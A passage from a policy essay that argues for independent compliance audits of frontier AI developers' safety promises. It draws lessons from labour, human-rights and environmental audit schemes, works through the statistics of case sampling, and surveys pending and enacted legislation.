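They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. METR has already done what they consider AAL-1 work by reviewing Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if companies and governments invested soon, but they were very unsure.

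A useful compliance review would have to reach AAL-2, where the auditor repeats some of the company's tests, compares its decision records with its policies, and can conclude that staff followed the rules for a particular release. At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of what the company says at face value.

The labels would also have helped readers of GNI's findings. GNI declared Yahoo compliant overall, although US secrecy law kept a class of government demands out of the assessment. Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, the auditor would have to state the level of assurance next to the conclusion and list what the audit left out and why.

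Their rules on access are also stricter than GNI's. Auditors could work in secure rooms or on monitored devices, and the company could not watch or influence their tests. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count that against it, whereas a GNI assessor only has to report a refusal. Findings would lapse when the company changed something they depended on, such as the model version.

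The independence rules would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they examine, and would bar audit firms from selling consulting to that company. Staff who move between the audit firm and the company would have to observe a cooling-off period, and the audit fee could not depend on the result. Audit firms should also avoid relying on one client for much of their income. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, which may be difficult to meet when there are so few frontier developers. A non-profit body would accredit the auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

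Someone other than the audited company would have to pay for audits at AAL-3 and above. Brundage and colleagues mention insurers, a regulator-run fund and an industry levy as possible sources, but don't recommend any of them yet. They wanted to see progress on this by the end of 2026.

That leaves AAL-2, the level the leading companies should be aiming for now, with safeguards similar to those that failed in Gujarat before the trial there. Letting companies choose their auditors seems to do more damage than letting them pay their auditors, so assigning auditors from a short list could remove much of the problem even if companies still paid them.

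### What companies and critics object to

The companies that build frontier models accept outside assessment in principle but want to control when and how it happens. The Frontier Model Forum says outsiders can complement a company's internal safety work but cannot replace it. It points out that repeating a company's tests takes a lot of time and computing power, that some test methods would reveal trade secrets, and that a model may answer the same question differently each time. These are fair objections to repeating every test, but they are weaker against a compliance review, which can establish from a calendar and an interview that the tests lasted one week.

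Cost is a weak objection for the largest developers, since even AAL-3 would cost them only a few million dollars a year. The shortage of qualified people is a stronger objection. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organisations employ only a few hundred people to evaluate the safety of frontier AI.

Critics mostly worry that the auditors will be too weak. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to bills under which developers would typically select and pay the private organisations that certify them. It proposes requiring liability insurance instead, which would give insurers a reason to be strict because they would lose their own money if they misjudged the risk. But an insurer can lose no more than it has, so it may pay little attention to disasters too large for it to cover, which are the ones the frameworks mainly address. Tech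 Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate.

Some auditors want rules for their own trade. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a working auditor argues that a credible market would protect careful firms from careless ones that undercut them. Desai's firm sells AI assurance, so it has an interest in the answer. But evidence from Gujarat supports the argument, because audits there usually paid too little to cover proper work.

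An honest review can also examine too little. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law on auditing AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior. The paper warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public.

### One review, link by link

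The hypothetical company whose managers cut four weeks of biology tests to one could break a second promise. Suppose its framework also says that if a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, filters must block such requests from the day of release. Its latest model could give such help, and the company switched on the filters in its chatbot but forgot them in a version for business customers. No outsider knows that the company has broken its promises on both testing and filters.

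| Link | Weak design | Strong design |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Appropriate" tests and safeguards before release | Four weeks of tests, and filters on every version |
| Assessor | The company picks a firm that hopes to return | An outside body assigns a qualified firm for several years |
| Access to evidence | Written policies and interviews with managers | Test logs, release records, a list of every version, and private interviews with staff the reviewer picks |
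| Determination | The company decides which findings it accepts | The reviewer gives a verdict on each promise, and an independent panel settles disputes |
| Publication | A statement that a review took place | The promises checked, the breaches found, and what the reviewer could not see |
| Consequence | The company considers the recommendations | No further release until the reviewer confirms the repair |

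If a safety framework required only "appropriate" tests, the company's managers could say that one week of testing was appropriate. The Global Network Initiative's good-faith standard is similarly loose, and no company is known to have failed it, while factory monitors working from a more specific code found many violations. However, a company that expects a strict check may promise two weeks of testing instead of four, so someone also has to judge whether the promise is good enough.

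An assessor that wants next year's contract has a reason to soften its findings, for example by describing the missing three weeks as "an opportunity to strengthen planning". The Gujarat trial suggests that an assessor assigned by an outside body would be more candid, and a term of several years would give it time to learn how the AI company works.

**Access to evidence.** A reviewer who read only the company's policy would confirm that it requires four weeks of testing. The test logs would show that testing stopped after one. To find the missing filters, the reviewer would first have to know that the business version existed. Similarly, a bank's reviewer cannot check a loan that the bank never identified as falling under the Equator Principles. The biologists could explain who cut the tests and why, but they probably wouldn't if a manager were outside the door, as one was at Russell Athletic's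 factory in Honduras.

**Determination.** The company might argue that the week was enough because the biologists worked long hours. A panel that excludes the company and its direct competitors should decide whether to accept that argument, and it should set the standard of proof before it knows the facts. In the Russell case, a monitor working for the Fair Labor Association (FLA) demanded near-certainty from the workers.

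Readers of a published report need to know that the filters were missing and for how long, but not how the filters work. Once the company has repaired the gap, the report can therefore identify the company and the breach without helping an attacker. Naming the company matters because outsiders could check the FLA's report on Foxconn but not its reports on unnamed factories.

Reviews should have consequences, because outside evaluators of AI already find many problems, often with no visible result. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 449 reports and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of these findings (86%), the company had not publicly described a specific and proportionate response that it credited to the evaluation. Companies may have fixed some of these problems quietly, but outsiders cannot tell which. Delaying an AI company's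 next release would put pressure on it, much as the threat of lost orders did on factories under the Bangladesh Accord.

### What eight cases can miss

GNI usually examines eight cases per company. Suppose an AI company makes thousands of safety decisions, such as approving a test result or changing a filter, and breaks its own rules in 1% of them. Each randomly chosen decision has a 99% chance of being clean. The chance that all eight are clean is 0.99^8, or about 92%, so the reviewer finds a breach with a probability of

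1 − 0.99^8 ≈ 8%.

Reviewing fifty cases would raise the chance of finding at least one breach to 39%. A 95% chance would require 299 cases, the smallest n for which 0.99^n is no more than 0.05. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every breach they see. A reviewer who recognised only half of them would have about a 4% chance with eight cases.

Reviewers also can't infer much from eight clean cases about how often the company breaks its rules. Even if 31% of its decisions were breaches, a random sample of eight would include none about one time in 20.

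This matters much more at an AI company, where one missing filter could help someone make a virus, than in a clothing factory, where monitors find many violations on each visit and a small sample gives a fair picture of conditions. The public would want to know about the decision on that filter, however good the company's average was.

A reviewer can improve the odds of finding a breach by checking the kinds of decisions where breaches are likely. At an AI company, these might include releases rushed to match a rival, test results just below a danger threshold, exceptions approved by a manager, and unusual versions for large customers. If 20% of such decisions broke the rules, a review of eight would find at least one breach 83% of the time. The reviewer should also pick some cases at random so that staff cannot predict which files will be checked. FSC certifiers already combine targeted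 and random selection. GNI lets companies veto the choice of cases, but an AI company should not have that power.

For the biggest decisions, the reviewer may be able to examine every case instead of a sample. If a company releases 20 models or major versions in a year and breaks its rules on one, a random sample of eight has a 40% chance of including it. A company of this size could afford to have all 20 examined.

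Incident reports can alert a reviewer to a breach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. But a company can skip three weeks of tests without causing an incident, in which case only its staff will know. Journalists, not assessors, revealed Google's Dragonfly project and Yahoo's email scanning. Reviewers therefore need a confidential channel for staff, and confidentiality agreements should state explicitly that employees may use it.

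Reviewers also need protection when they report serious concerns. According to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, California's legislators removed protections for outside evaluators from the bill at the last minute. A company can use a confidentiality agreement to stop an evaluator from reporting a grave concern to the company's board, a regulator or the public, even when many people are in imminent danger.

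### How far the comparison holds

The FLA's members buy from thousands of factories, while only a small number of companies develop frontier AI. An audit firm with so few possible clients would lose a large part of its market if it lost one. If AI companies judged one another, as GNI's members do, they would be judging their closest rivals. But having so few companies also means that a reviewing body could examine every leading developer every year, which nobody could do with factories or forests.

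The pace of change is a more serious difference. GNI assesses companies only every two to three years, and an AI company would replace its model several times in that period. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, examining each major release as it happens, and monitoring settings automatically. Homewood and colleagues note that if reviews are tied to releases, staff who behave better when they expect a reviewer will do so when it matters most.

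The Electronic Frontier Foundation left GNI because the law could stop companies from revealing secret government orders, and no contract could change that. Most of an AI company's secrets, by contrast, are its own, and it can show them to a reviewer if it chooses. But some will concern national security, and a thief who copied a model could run it without the company's safeguards.

Factory inspectors also have standards that AI reviewers lack. Engineers broadly agree on what a fire door must do, but there is no settled view of how safe a frontier model must be or which tests would prove it. A compliance review avoids this problem by checking whether the company kept its own promises. But a cautious company with a demanding framework can then fail while a reckless one with a vague framework passes.

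Victims' testimony may be the hardest part of human rights assessments to replace in reviews of AI companies. Dismissed workers in Honduras told investigators about the threats they had heard, and villagers near a dam can see whether compensation has arrived. If an AI company skips a test, anyone could be in danger without knowing it. Employees are the closest substitute, but they depend on the company for their pay and may profit from a quick release.

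In other ways an AI company should be easier to examine. Its important decisions happen in a few offices and computer systems, and its tests normally leave records of what staff ran and when. If the company keeps a copy of the model, a reviewer can also repeat a disputed test, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated pollution readings, whereas a labour auditor cannot rerun a conversation in which a manager threatened a worker. But some decisions may leave no record, such as one that two executives reach over lunch, and the company controls the records that do exist. Detecting a skilful attempt to hide or alter them is a task for AAL-3 or AAL-4.

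### What a contract can do, and what needs a law

The lessons about evidence apply to AI with little change. A company could already sign a contract that gives a reviewer its test logs, allows private interviews, and lets the reviewer choose which cases to examine and publish the result. It could also let an outside body choose the reviewer, and promise to delay a release after a serious breach. None of this requires new technology or an agreed standard of safety.

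A contract cannot bind a company that refuses to sign, or one that signs and then declines to renew. Large American banks left the Equator Principles without any penalty from the scheme, and Anthropic rewrote its own framework when it no longer wanted to keep a promise. Only a law can require every frontier developer to accept a review, including those least likely to volunteer. A law is also needed to compel a company to hand over evidence, to punish false statements, and to protect employees and reviewers who break a confidentiality agreement to report a grave danger. A compulsory levy would give reviewers an income that no single company could withdraw.

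According to a California Assembly analysis, a draft of SB 53 would have required developers to undergo annual third-party audits of compliance with their own safety protocols, but the final law left this out. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* criticizes New York's law for leaving outside assessment almost entirely to the developers.

Legislators have since focused on creating a supply of auditors. CIO Dive reports that California's governor has signed SB 813, which sets out how third-party organisations can assess AI models for compliance with state law, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. However, the Institute for Law & AI describes SB 813 as having failed. Connecticut is starting a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verification organisations, whose certificates would help a developer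 in court. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors. But the Institute for Law & AI points out that developers would typically still choose and pay the auditors under these schemes.

A government could choose the auditors, but it can also have reasons to be lenient, and PBS News has reported concerns about the independence of the federal centre that tests AI models. Brundage and colleagues would protect their proposed oversight body with money from several sources, a board appointed by more than one government, and many board seats for people from outside both the AI and auditing industries. FSC's three chambers show that a divided board can work for decades, but also that small NGOs may not have the time to use their votes.
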